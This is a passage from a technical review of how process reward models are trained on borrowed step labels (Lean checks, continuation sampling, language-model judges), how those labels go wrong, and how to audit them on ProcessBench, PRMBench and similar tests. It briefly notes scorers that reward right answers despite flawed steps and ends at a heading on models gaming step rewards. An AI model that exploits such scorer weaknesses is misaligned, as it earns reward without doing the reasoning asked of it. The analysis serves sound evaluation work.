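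The Llama PRM also improved on ProcessBench, although its synthetic training examples contained no mathematics. Its F1 rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. Pisano and Navigli's two Llama PRMs trained on PRM800K scored 45.3 and 46.9, at least 26 points higher. A Qwen mathematics model trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 in their comparison, but it is a less fair reference point because it started out stronger in mathematics.

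The rise shows that something useful carried over from invented logic to mathematics, though it may have been quite basic. A scorer that accepts every solution gets an F1 of zero however well it ranks steps, so a very low F1 can result from a badly placed cut-off alone. Kamoi and colleagues' results suggest that this was part of the problem, since their untrained Llama 3.1 8B already ranked a correct ProcessBench step above an incorrect one about two-thirds of the time. Chi and Wang's training may have taught the model where to set the cut-off more than how to recognise a mathematical error. A control trained on the same chains with scrambled labels would help separate these effects.

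Extrapolating the trend would also be unwise. If every fourfold increase in data kept adding nine points, reaching 56.5 would take more than five million examples. Pisano and Navigli's planning-only PRM had several hundred thousand examples and scored no higher than Chi and Wang's. Even the rise so far was uneven. On one set of olympiad problems, F1 fell from 5.3 to 4.1 before reaching 18.6.

### Attaching the checks to ordinary proofs

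The newer *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) brings the source task closer to the target. A language model proves a theorem in ordinary mathematical prose and writes a formal version beside each sentence. The proof checker Lean tests the formal version, and the result becomes the sentence's label. Everything after the first failure counts as incorrect. The PRM trains only on the prose. The dataset has 152,005 labelled steps from 10,634 proofs.

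The team trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on these labels and on PRM800K, with the same method and the same number of updates. Each test has its own measure of accuracy, out of 100:

| Test | Untrained | PRM800K | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, from the same source as the Lean labels | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify, difficult proofs | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench, olympiad proofs | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
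| PRMBench, first errors | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench, short solutions | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Training on the Lean labels worked better for proofs, while training on PRM800K worked better for short solutions like those it contains. This is what we would expect if the training data's resemblance to the target task matters more than the exactness of its labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so the proofs themselves may account for some of the gain.

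The labels are also no longer exact once they move from the formal version to the prose. Lean's verdict on a formal step is certain, but whether it applies to the corresponding sentence depends on a language model's judgment. A sentence can be sound even though its formal version fails on a technicality. In a first audit, a strong language model found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labeled "incorrect". The team traced many of these cases to four kinds of formal failure and removed those categories, in which the auditor judged 77% to 93% of the flagged steps sound. But in each of the two largest remaining categories, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

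### Do exact labels teach the wrong errors?

Exact labels are of little use if they teach a scorer to spot errors that people and models rarely make in prose. This objection applies most strongly to Chi and Wang's data. Mix-ups between "and", "or" and "exactly one of" make up 54% of their planted errors, and few arguments about law or biology depend on these distinctions. About a quarter of the errors are more familiar: ignoring a condition, reversing an "if–then" rule, using a fact before establishing it, or arguing in a circle. The paper does not break down its results by type of error, so these familiar errors could account for most of the effect.

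Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Graph Reasoning Process makes LLMs more Generalized Reasoners*, also plant errors. They print out the steps of algorithms that solve problems about networks, then alter some of them by adding a connection or changing a calculation. For more variety, they add less exact labels from continuation sampling. Their PRM beat majority voting on four mathematics tests, but they built it on a model that already specialised in mathematics and did not test that model without the network data.

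The errors in FoVer are ones that models actually made, and some could happen only with symbols. In one labelled step, a model applies a fact about "BA" to "B". Others are ordinary slips, such as a wrong sum in a calculation about someone's age. Kamoi and colleagues do not count how many errors are of each type, but they show a FoVer model detecting an error unlike anything in its training. A solution had placed Sarah at an art show during the hours when someone saw her in the office. The model without FoVer training gave that step a score of 0.94, and the FoVer model gave it 0.06.

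Pisano and Navigli reply most directly to the objection. They read 100 cases and concluded that planning data helped PRMs detect when a solution sets up the problem wrongly, for example by ruling out arrangements that the question allows. They suggest that a planning scorer learns to check whether an action's conditions are met, and that making an unjustified assumption in prose is similar to taking an action whose conditions are not met. This is plausible, but they give no counts, and a PRM that flags more steps of every kind will also flag more bad set-ups.

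The objection is weakest for the Lean labels, since the errors occur in real attempts at proofs and the most common one is an unjustified assumption. But in all these sources, the facts are given in the problem, so the scorer is not trained to check whether they are true. It can learn that a conclusion needs support without learning that beta-oxidation needs riboflavin or that a doctor should ask about allergies.

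### When to use exact labels

Exact labels are enough when the target task is also formal. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model to write Lean proofs and uses the result of Lean's check on each step as the reward, so it needs no PRM. Developers can sometimes make a prose task partly formal. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model writes a structured formal statement next to each explanation, and a solution gets the highest reward only if every step passes a formal check.

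Developers whose target task is in ordinary prose can fall back on training with formal labels alone if they have no labels from a closer task. This usually beats an untrained judge, and trying it takes little data, since Kamoi and colleagues got similar results with 10,000 steps and with 40,000.

Mixing makes sense when the available prose labels are noisy or cover the wrong subject, as with Math-Shepherd or the non-mathematical questions in MR-Ben. The most consistent side effect is a stricter scorer, so developers should check how many correct solutions it rejects. When good labels already exist for one well-defined task, adding other sources can make the scorer worse. FoVer's proof data alone gave 90.4% on school word problems, but adding its logic data lowered this to 88.4%.

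The case for training on exact labels first and target labels second is mostly theoretical. The second stage could correct habits learned in the first, such as objecting to harmless rounding. But Pisano and Navigli tried only the reverse order, adding planning data to a finished PRM, and Kamoi and colleagues stopped after the first stage. A developer who tries this order should also train a second scorer on the target labels alone, to find out whether the first stage helped.

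## Writing a rule that labels steps, and the biases it brings in

Formal checkers give exact labels, but only for problems that can be written in a formal language. For ordinary prose, developers usually write a general rule and have a computer apply it to every step. The nearest-number rule for touchdowns was a simple example, and it failed whenever another number was closer to the word. PRM developers mostly use two broader rules. They either have a model finish the solution from a given step and check its answer, or ask a language model whether the step is correct. Both rules make systematic mistakes, which a PRM trained on the labels can learn.

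### Finishing the solution from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, gave continuation sampling its usual form. They define a good step as one that can still lead to the right answer. To label step t, a model called the completer reads the question and the first t steps, then finishes the solution N times. If a₁, …, a_N are the answers it reaches and a* is the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

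- Hard label: 1 if at least one of a₁, …, a_N equals a*, and 0 otherwise.
- Soft label: the number of answers equal to a*, divided by N.

If three of eight continuations end in the right answer, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. The soft label is an estimate of V, the chance of success from that point. A hard label of 1 means the step is treated as correct, on the assumption that only a correct beginning can lead to a correct answer.

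Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to school word problems (GSM8K) and 270,000 to competition problems (MATH), using eight continuations per step. To check the method, they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels matched the hand labels on 86% of steps. Agreement was 85% with a smaller completer and 75% with a rule that accepts a step if its number appears in a reference solution.

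In this check, accuracy fell when the team sampled more than four continuations. The labels were also much further from the human ones when the completer had not trained on the questions it was labelling. A developer with a new target task will often be in that position.

### Searching for the first error by halves

Labelling every step of a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations if each step gets eight. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* introduces OmegaPRM, a method that needs fewer because it looks only for the first error. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples continuations from the middle. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the error should be in the second half; if all fail, it should be in the first half. The method then repeats this on the half that should contain the error, until it has narrowed the search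 to one step. Sixteen steps need four rounds, or 32 continuations. With k continuations per round and M steps, the number of continuations grows with k log M instead of kM.

The Google researchers also kept the sampled continuations and searched them for errors, starting with ones that had gone wrong from a promising position. This method produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step with the same amount of computation. They trained a PRM on a tenth of these labels and used it to weight the votes of 64 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. Accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 67.6% using a PRM trained on PRM800K and 67.2% using plain majority voting.

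Halving works only if each verdict is right. Suppose the first mistake is in step 12, but all eight continuations from step 8 fail by chance. The search then never checks the steps after 8, and it marks a correct step as the first mistake. Labelling every step could expose the problem, because a successful continuation from step 10 would contradict the failures from step 8.

### Why the labels are wrong so often

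If one continuation from a step succeeds with probability p, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Labelled correct, N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

If the completer has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem from a correct step, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight continuations fail and the rule labels the step as wrong. Sampling 32 continuations cuts that risk to 3%.

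Suppose the completer notices and repairs a wrong step 10% of the time. The rule labels that step correct 57% of the time with eight continuations and 97% of the time with 32. More continuations give a better estimate of p, but they can't distinguish the two steps because p is the same for both. Wang and colleagues also attribute the fall in accuracy beyond four continuations to wrong steps labelled as correct.

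A completer can also reach the right answer without fixing the error. In the solution about Sam's bread, the wrong sum in step 2 still led to the right answer. If just one of eight continuations also reached the right answer, the wrong sum would get a hard label of 1.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of mistake in ProcessBench's 3,400 human-labelled solutions. They had four models act as completers and measured how often each could solve each question from scratch. Labels that placed the error too early were usually on questions the completer rarely solved. When a strong Qwen model placed the error too late, it could usually solve the question easily, which suggests that it had been repairing the mistakes. A Llama model's late labels were spread more evenly across easy and hard questions.

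A stronger completer therefore fails less often after correct steps but repairs more wrong ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares hard labels from seven Qwen completers with human labels from PRM800K. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Wang and colleagues measured 86%, but they used school word problems, which are easier to finish from a correct step, and their completer had been trained on the questions.

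### Correcting sampled labels

Requiring more than one success before accepting a step rejects some wrong steps that the completer happened to repair, but it also rejects correct steps in hard problems. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests stricter cut-offs on three million training examples with eight continuations per step. The PRMs got steadily worse as the team raised the cut-off in stages from zero to seven successes out of eight.

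A single success means different things on different questions, so Ding and colleagues adjust for difficulty. If c is the share of successful continuations from a step and SC is the share of successful attempts at the whole question, the adjusted label is

min(c / SC, 1).

Suppose two of eight continuations succeed, so c is 0.25. If the completer solves the question a quarter of the time, the label becomes 1, because the step has not hurt its chances. If it always solves the question, the label stays at 0.25 and the step looks suspicious. Ding and colleagues use these softer labels only near the point where continuations stop succeeding, because the true error is often a step or two earlier. Their PRM reached an F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench.

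The adjustment alone cannot identify a repair. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* instead has a language model discount any successful continuation that repairs the step. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%. That is still low, partly because checking for repairs does not help when an unrelated failure follows a correct step.

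To correct the remaining errors, the researchers trained a PRM, replaced any label that differed greatly from the PRM's score, and trained again. F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after discounting repairs and 57.4 after the repeated training. Replacing labels helps only if the PRM is usually right where its scores differ from them. Otherwise, the replacements add the PRM's mistakes to the next round of training data. Using the final PRM to choose among eight solutions gave an average accuracy of 75.9%, barely above the 75.8% from majority voting.

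### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can judge a step without finishing the solution, so a continuation that reaches the right answer by luck cannot distort the label. But the labels depend on what the developer puts in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to label the 14-subject data for VersaPRM. Their prompt included the right answer and defined three grades: good for correct and verifiable steps that fit the task, bad for incorrect, unverifiable or irrelevant ones, and OK for cases in between. The model looked for the first bad step, and they discarded all later steps.

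They then checked the labels on 30 questions, reading one solution per question that the judge had passed and two that it had faulted. They agreed with 83% of the passes (about 25 of 30) and 70% of the faults (about 42 of 60). Weighting these rates by the number of passed and faulted solutions, they estimate that about 75% of the solutions in the full dataset are labeled correctly. The 83% is based on only 30 solutions, so it could easily be off by more than ten percentage points. For comparison, they cite an informal estimate that PRM800K's human labels are about 80% accurate.

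When they removed the step definitions and the right answer from the prompt, agreement on the 60 faulted solutions fell only to 62%. On the 30 passed solutions it fell to 7%, or about two solutions, which is much worse than random guessing. People had accepted about 25 of those 30, so the judge must have rejected nearly all of the sound ones. Without the definitions and the answer, it had apparently become far too strict.

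### When showing the answer helps

Rahman and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because their best labels came from a judge that never saw the answer. They generated eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, had Qwen3-32B judge the steps in several ways, and trained a separate PRM on each set of labels. The PRMs scored as follows on ProcessBench:

| How the judge labelled the training data | F1 |
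|---|---|
| One judgment, without the answer | 63.9 |
| One judgment, which the judge then criticised and revised | 65.8 |
| With the answer | 66.4 |
| 16 judgments without the answer, majority vote on the whole solution | 66.6 |
| 16 judgments without the answer, majority vote on each step | 67.5 |

Rahman and colleagues argue that the answer anchors the judge, so that it accepts flawed steps when the final answer matches and rejects sound ones when it doesn't. This is plausible, and Sam's bread is the kind of solution where anchoring would do harm. But they do not state how many judgments the judge made with the answer in view. If it made only one, voting rather than anchoring could explain its small deficit, and sixteen votes with the answer might have done better still.

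Their results agree with those of Zeng and colleagues when only single judgments are compared. Giving the judge the answer improved single judgments in both experiments, raising F1 from 63.9 to 66.4 in this one. Zeng and colleagues also removed the step definitions, so removing the answer may account for only part of the large drop they found. A judge can also often solve a mathematics problem without being given the answer, whereas on a question about law or biology the answer may supply a fact the judge lacks.

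Developers should therefore always define the grades in the prompt. For mathematics, they can take a vote over several judgments instead of showing the judge the answer. This also works with weaker judges. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, voting on each step raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1. Withholding the answer is riskier in a subject that depends on specialist facts, so it is worth labelling a small sample with and without the answer and checking the labels by hand.

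### Sampled, judge-made and human labels compared

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares both rules with human labels. The Qwen team labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by continuation sampling and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. They trained a third PRM on 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K. The table shows the share of flawed solutions in which each PRM found the first error and the share of correct solutions it accepted. The last two columns are averages over all the ProcessBench sets and over seven best-of-8 tests.

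| Source of labels | School problems: errors found / correct accepted | Olympiad problems: errors found / correct accepted | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation sampling | 62.3% / 91.2% | 12.7% / 41.3% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 44.0% / 99.0% | 24.7% / 97.1% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 53.1% / 95.3% | 35.7% / 87.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on sampled labels accepted 91.2% of correct solutions to school problems but only 41.3% of correct solutions to olympiad problems. The formula predicts this, because in hard problems many continuations fail after correct steps, so the PRM learns to score correct steps too low. By contrast, the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted almost every correct olympiad solution but missed three-quarters of the errors, presumably because the judge had missed many of them too.

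Sampled labels can also make a PRM too lenient rather than too strict. One that the Qwen team trained on Wang and colleagues' labels accepted 93.8% of correct olympiad solutions but found only 7.4% of the errors. Perhaps Wang and colleagues' completer often reached the right answer from a flawed partial solution because it had been trained on versions of the questions.

The human labels did best at finding errors, even though they were the fewest. This comparison is less controlled than the one between the two rules, because the people labelled different solutions, all to problems from the MATH dataset.

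In best-of-8, the order reverses, though the three PRMs are only a point apart and none matched majority voting's 66.2%. This test counts only final answers, so it doesn't penalize a PRM for accepting a right answer with flawed steps. The Qwen team had multiplied the step scores, which suits PRMs trained on human or judge-made labels. PRMs trained on sampled labels did better when the team used only the last step's score, since each of their scores already predicts whether the final answer will be right.

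### Errors that more data removes and errors that it reinforces

Collecting more labels can make up for some kinds of labelling error but not others. Suppose a labeller flips each label at random with probability η. A step that is correct with probability q then has an average label of (1 − 2η)q + η. When η is 0.1, steps that are certainly correct average 0.9 and steps that are certainly wrong average 0.1. The flips narrow the gap but don't change the order, so a PRM with enough data can still learn it.

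Random errors do make learning slower. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the average squared size of the correction that one noisy label makes to a scorer that is already right:

[(1 − 4η) q(1 − q) + η] × ‖φ‖²,

where φ is the list of numbers with which the scorer represents the step. For a step with q = 0.99, the part in square brackets is about 0.01 without flips and 0.11 when a tenth of the labels are flipped. Nearly all of the correction is then noise, and the scorer needs more examples to average it out. The same work argues that steps labelled correct on the strength of very few successful continuations behave much like flipped labels, because those successes are often accidental.

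Systematic errors depend on the step itself, and more data doesn't remove them. For example, a correct step in a hard problem might have a 10% chance of success, while a wrong step in an easy problem might be repaired by the completer 30% of the time. With eight continuations, the hard label would be 1 for 57% of steps like the first and 94% of steps like the second. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would score the wrong step higher, and ten times as much data would only reinforce that ranking.

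Voting among judgments has the same limit. One judgment agreed with Rahman and colleagues' hand-made step labels 76% of the time, and a vote of 16 agreed 89% of the time. If each judgment had an independent 76% chance of being right on every step, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreement therefore probably comes from steps that the judge tends to misread the same way each time, or from mistakes in the hand-made labels, and another 16 votes would correct few of these.

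### Keeping only the labels on which both rules agree

If the two rules make different systematic errors, a developer can use each to check the other. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team kept a solution only if continuation sampling and the judge agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. This filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on the remaining solutions did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the labels from continuation sampling, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

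A verdict is more likely to be right when both rules agree on it. As a rough illustration, suppose each rule gives the right verdict on 60% of solutions and otherwise picks one of ten wrong verdicts at random. The rules will agree on about 38% of solutions, and 96% of those shared verdicts will be right. Real errors are less random, so the true gain is smaller.

The filter also affects the choice between hard and soft labels, on which earlier results conflict. Wang and colleagues found little difference between PRMs trained on each. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* reports 70.1% accuracy at judging steps with soft labels, against 63.3% with hard labels. The Qwen team found little difference on three million unfiltered examples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that passed the filter. Before filtering, a hard label may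 be wrong where a soft label would still record that few completions from the step succeeded. Once the judge has confirmed that a step is correct, a soft label below 1 mostly reflects the completer's later failures. The team used filtered hard labels for the 7-billion-parameter PRM it released, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

The filter cannot catch a mistake that both rules make. The completers and the judge in this experiment were all Qwen models, so they may have had similar blind spots. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. Using a judge from another developer may help, although models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

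Filtering may also leave the PRM with few examples of hard problems and of solutions that recover from a mistake, because the two rules probably disagree most on these. Developers can check for this by reading a sample of the discarded solutions. If many resemble solutions to the target task, developers will need human labels for those cases.

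## Testing borrowed labels on the target task before relying on them

Voting, filtering and better prompts can all improve borrowed labels, but someone has to read some solutions from the target task to find out how often the labels are still wrong there. Auditing a hundred or so solutions is enough to catch serious problems before training starts, and the same procedure works later for a scorer trained on the labels. An audit can't catch failures that appear only once a model trains against the scorer.

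### Choosing solutions and marking them

The solutions should come from the model that the developer plans to score or train. Labels often fail on only some kinds of solutions, so the sample should cover every combination of short and long solutions, easy and hard questions, and right and wrong answers. Taking 15 solutions from each of these eight groups gives a total of 120.

People who know the subject then mark the first error in each solution, or mark the solution as sound. They should not see the borrowed labels, because someone who knows a step has been flagged may look for reasons to agree.

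Marking the first error in a solution is hard even for experts. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics. The annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions but told them to check every step. Three people marked each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three agreed. On the hardest problems, the first three agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions because too few annotators agreed.

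Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected similar labels for science and logic in *LSR-Ben*. Annotators who disagreed read each other's reasons and had two chances to change their minds. Marking one solution took about ten minutes, so two people would each need about 20 hours to mark 120 solutions.

Benchmarks can discard disputed solutions, but an audit should count them separately. These solutions are probably harder than average, and a large number of them suggests that the target task lacks a clear definition of a good step. Replacing the annotators with a language model is also risky if it comes from the same family as the model that made the labels. Yang and colleagues describe this as a circular test.

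### Separate error rates for sound and faulty steps

Overall agreement is a poor measure when most steps are sound. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested scorers on mathematics solutions averaging 13.4 steps, 2.1 of them faulty. A scorer that accepted every step would agree with about 84% of those labels. ReasonEval-7B, an open PRM, accepted 95.5% of the sound steps and caught 21.2% of the faulty ones, which also gives about 84% agreement.

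*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes this kind of leniency partly to training data in which correct steps greatly outnumber incorrect ones. Scorers can also be too strict. Zheng and colleagues found that one medical scorer caught 83.8% of faulty steps on MedPRMBench but often flagged correct steps as faulty.

An audit should therefore report at least these four figures, ignoring all steps after the first error:

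- the share of sound steps that the labels wrongly flag;
- the share of first errors that they miss;
- the share of fully sound solutions with at least one false flag;
- the share of faulty solutions in which the first flag falls on the right step.

A low rate of false flags per step can still ruin many solutions. Under minimum aggregation, a single flagged step is enough to sink a solution. If the labels wrongly flag a share f of sound steps, and the mistakes are independent, the share of sound solutions with k steps that get at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ:

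| Sound steps wrongly flagged | 5-step solutions | 10-step solutions | 20-step solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

In practice, false flags tend to cluster, which changes how many solutions they affect. At a rate of 5% per step, a 20-step solution has one false flag on average. If false flags always came in groups of four, only a quarter of the solutions would have any. The audit should therefore count wrongly flagged solutions instead of calculating their number from the rate per step.

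Finding the first error is also harder than judging steps one at a time. Chi and Wang found that, on 100 solutions of seven to ten steps, Gemini-3.1 judged 94.1% of steps correctly but identified the first error in 82.5% of solutions.

A scorer that outputs numbers also needs a cut-off below which a step counts as faulty. Sun and colleagues chose cut-offs using 40 solutions per subject, half of which were sound, and left those solutions out of the test. Choosing the cut-off on the audit solutions would make the scorer look better than it is.

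### How many solutions an audit needs

Zeng and colleagues' 83% agreement on passed solutions came from 25 matches in 30. A standard 95% interval for such a result (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of solutions and z is 1.96. For 25 in 30 it runs from about 66% to 93%, so the labels could be good or rather poor. With 250 matches in 300, it would run from 79% to 87%.

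It is tempting to get a larger n by counting steps instead of solutions. But steps from one solution are not independent observations, because they share a question, a writing style and often a single misunderstanding. A labeller that misreads the question may get six steps wrong for the same reason. A common correction divides the number of steps by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of steps per solution and ρ measures how strongly mistakes within a solution go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

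Rahman and colleagues found 89% agreement on 788 steps, but those steps came from only 75 solutions. If the correlation between steps in the same solution (ρ) were 0.3, for illustration, the 788 steps would count as about 205 independent steps, and the confidence interval would widen from 87–91% to 84–93%. Even a very long solution would then count as no more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent steps. Reading more solutions therefore narrows the interval much more than choosing longer ones.

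Having several solutions to one question raises the same problem. The 4,622 records in Zheng's *StrictPRMBench* (2026) came from seven scorers but covered only 847 questions. To account for this in the intervals, Zheng drew questions at random with replacement, kept all the records for each, and recalculated the result. Zheng repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. An audit can use the same method, which doesn't require estimating ρ.

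### Proceed, filter or stop

Before they see the results, developers should decide how many mistakes they can tolerate. The right limits depend on the use. A tutoring tool that interrupts students needs to raise few false flags, while a tool that sends suspicious solutions to a human reviewer can raise more if it misses few errors.

Suppose a developer will accept false flags on up to 25% of sound solutions and will accept missing up to 40% of first errors. An invented audit of 60 sound and 60 faulty solutions gives these results, with 95% intervals:

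| Length | Sound solutions wrongly flagged | First errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 of 30 (2–21%) | 5 of 30 (7–34%) |
| Long | 10 of 30 (19–51%) | 10 of 30 (19–51%) |

The developer can proceed with the labels on short solutions, because both intervals lie within the limits. The audit is inconclusive for long solutions, so the developer can filter them out of the training data or audit more of them. If a larger audit found false flags on 40 of 120 sound long solutions, the interval would be 26–42%, which is entirely above the limit, and the developer should stop using those labels and collect new ones. After any filtering, the developer needs to audit a fresh sample of the remaining labels, because a filter chosen to fit one set of audit results will seem to work better on that set than it does on new data.

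Overall figures need weighting if the sample doesn't match the model's normal output. Here, 12 of 60 sound solutions (20%) had false flags, but half of those 60 were long. If only one in ten sound solutions is long in practice, the expected rate is 0.9 × 6.7% + 0.1 × 33.3%, or about 9%.

### What ProcessBench and PRMBench measure

Public benchmarks can rule out a weak scorer before anyone pays for an audit. ProcessBench's 3,400 human-annotated solutions come from twelve open models and cover mathematics problems from school exercises to olympiad questions. If a scorer finds the first error in a share a of the faulty solutions and accepts a share b of the correct ones, its score is

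F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

The harmonic mean penalises a scorer that does well on only one kind of solution. A scorer with 0.3 on one kind and 0.9 on the other gets 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.60.

The best ProcessBench score found for 2026 is 84.4, which Sun and colleagues measured for the general-purpose model Gemini-3.8-flash when it reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini had already scored higher in 2024, at 87.9. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report 75.8 in *GPRM* for a specialised PRM with 14 billion parameters.

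PRMBench has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Song and colleagues started with correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o plant errors in most of them. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results and judged over 92% of the changes correct. The benchmark's nine categories include redundant steps, circular reasoning, contradictions, missing conditions and false statements made with confidence. The score averages two F1 values, one for detecting faulty steps and one for recognising sound steps. Each F1 value combines precision and recall, so PRMBench scores are not comparable with ProcessBench scores.

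People scored 83.8 on PRMBench, and the best model in the original tests scored 68.8. The same 14-billion-parameter PRM scored 74.6, the best result found for 2026. Its developers also trained it on hard examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's problems, so some of its lead may come from familiarity with those problems.

A PRM that scores well in mathematics can do poorly in other subjects, so it still needs an audit in the subject where it will be used. A 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM from the Qwen team scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but averaged 37.4 on Sun and colleagues' science and logic solutions. VersaPRM, trained on many subjects, scored 51.5 on ProcessBench but beat the much larger Qwen model in biology, 44.3 to 33.6. A developer who used the mathematics scores to choose between them for biology would have picked the worse model.

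### Why a good best-of-N result can hide poor step judgments

Many developers instead test scorers with best-of-N because it needs only an answer key. This test can give a lower score to the PRM that is better at detecting bad steps. Suppose one of eight solutions reaches the right answer through bad reasoning and the other seven reach wrong answers. A PRM that misses the bad step may select the solution with the right answer, while one that catches it may select a solution with a wrong answer because its mistake is harder to detect.

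*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* shows how little best-of-N can reveal. The Qwen team took the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but faulty steps. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels found the first error in an average of 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for a PRM trained on human labels. In best-of-8, the two scored 64.3% and 64.9%. (The averages for finding errors give equal weight to four sets of problems, one of which has only seven cases. A single case in that set moves the average by 3.6 points, but that is far too little to explain the gap.)

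The test also left little room for scorers to differ. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 74.7% of questions, and majority voting already scored 66.2%, so even a perfect scorer could have gained only 8.5 points over majority voting.

A PRM can also do well in best-of-N by judging answers instead of steps. The Qwen team checked which step in each solution got the lowest score, since that step has the most influence on the solution's score when a developer takes the minimum of the step scores or multiplies them. Four open PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The team concludes that developing PRMs to do well in best-of-N has made some of them behave more like ORMs.

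Song and colleagues found almost no relationship between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy across seven PRMs, with a rank correlation of −0.05. Seven PRMs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the two measures ranked some of them very differently. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMBench score, 47.0, yet its best-of-8 accuracy was 74.3%, higher than the 73.4% of the Qwen team's smaller PRM.

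The aggregation rule can also change which solutions a scorer chooses, even when accuracy stays the same. Zheng gave the Qwen PRM 32 solutions to each of 500 school problems and combined its step scores in two ways, by multiplying them and by taking their geometric mean, which corrects for length. Both methods led to correct answers on 447 problems, but they chose different solutions on 121. Zheng also deleted a step from one solution in each set and had the scorers judge it again. On average across seven scorers and two datasets, the deletion changed the chosen solution 9.6 percentage points more often with multiplication than with the geometric mean. For the Qwen PRM, the difference was only one to two points. An audit should therefore test the scorer with the aggregation rule that the developer will use.

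### Cases to include on purpose

A random sample may contain too few of the solutions most likely to be mislabeled. The audit should deliberately add three kinds of these solutions and report their results separately so that they don't distort the overall rates.

Solutions with right answers but faulty steps are especially important test cases when the borrowed labels come from continuation sampling. Among ProcessBench solutions with right answers, 3.5% had a faulty step on school problems, 18.8% on competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two harder sets. At 18.8%, finding 30 such cases would mean reading about 160 solutions with right answers. On easier tasks, where they are rarer, it is more practical to plant errors in correct solutions without changing the final answer, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

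An audit should also cover correct solutions that use unusual methods. PRMBench includes alternative correct solutions, and the open PRMs averaged 95.3 on them, but this category contains no faulty steps, so a PRM that accepts every step gets full marks. One PRM scored 99.8 there but caught only 13.0% of faulty steps elsewhere in the benchmark. The audit should therefore pair each unusual solution with a faulty version that uses the same method. It should also include solutions that explore a dead end before recovering. When Zhang and colleagues let their scorer read the later steps, the share of cases in which it misplaced the first error fell from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising useful detours.

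Finally, the audit should include confident false statements about the target subject, such as the claim that beta-oxidation depends on biotin. The large Qwen PRM scored 78.6 on PRMBench's confident false statements, its best result in any category with planted errors. But when the first error in Sun and colleagues' solutions was a false piece of outside knowledge, the same PRM missed it 72.5% of the time. Four leading PRMs missed an average of 67.2% of these errors, compared with 28.9% for four general-purpose models. An expert in the target subject can collect examples by noting which facts the model tends to get wrong, and should write the false statements as fluently as the true ones around them.

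## Training on borrowed step rewards, and how models game them

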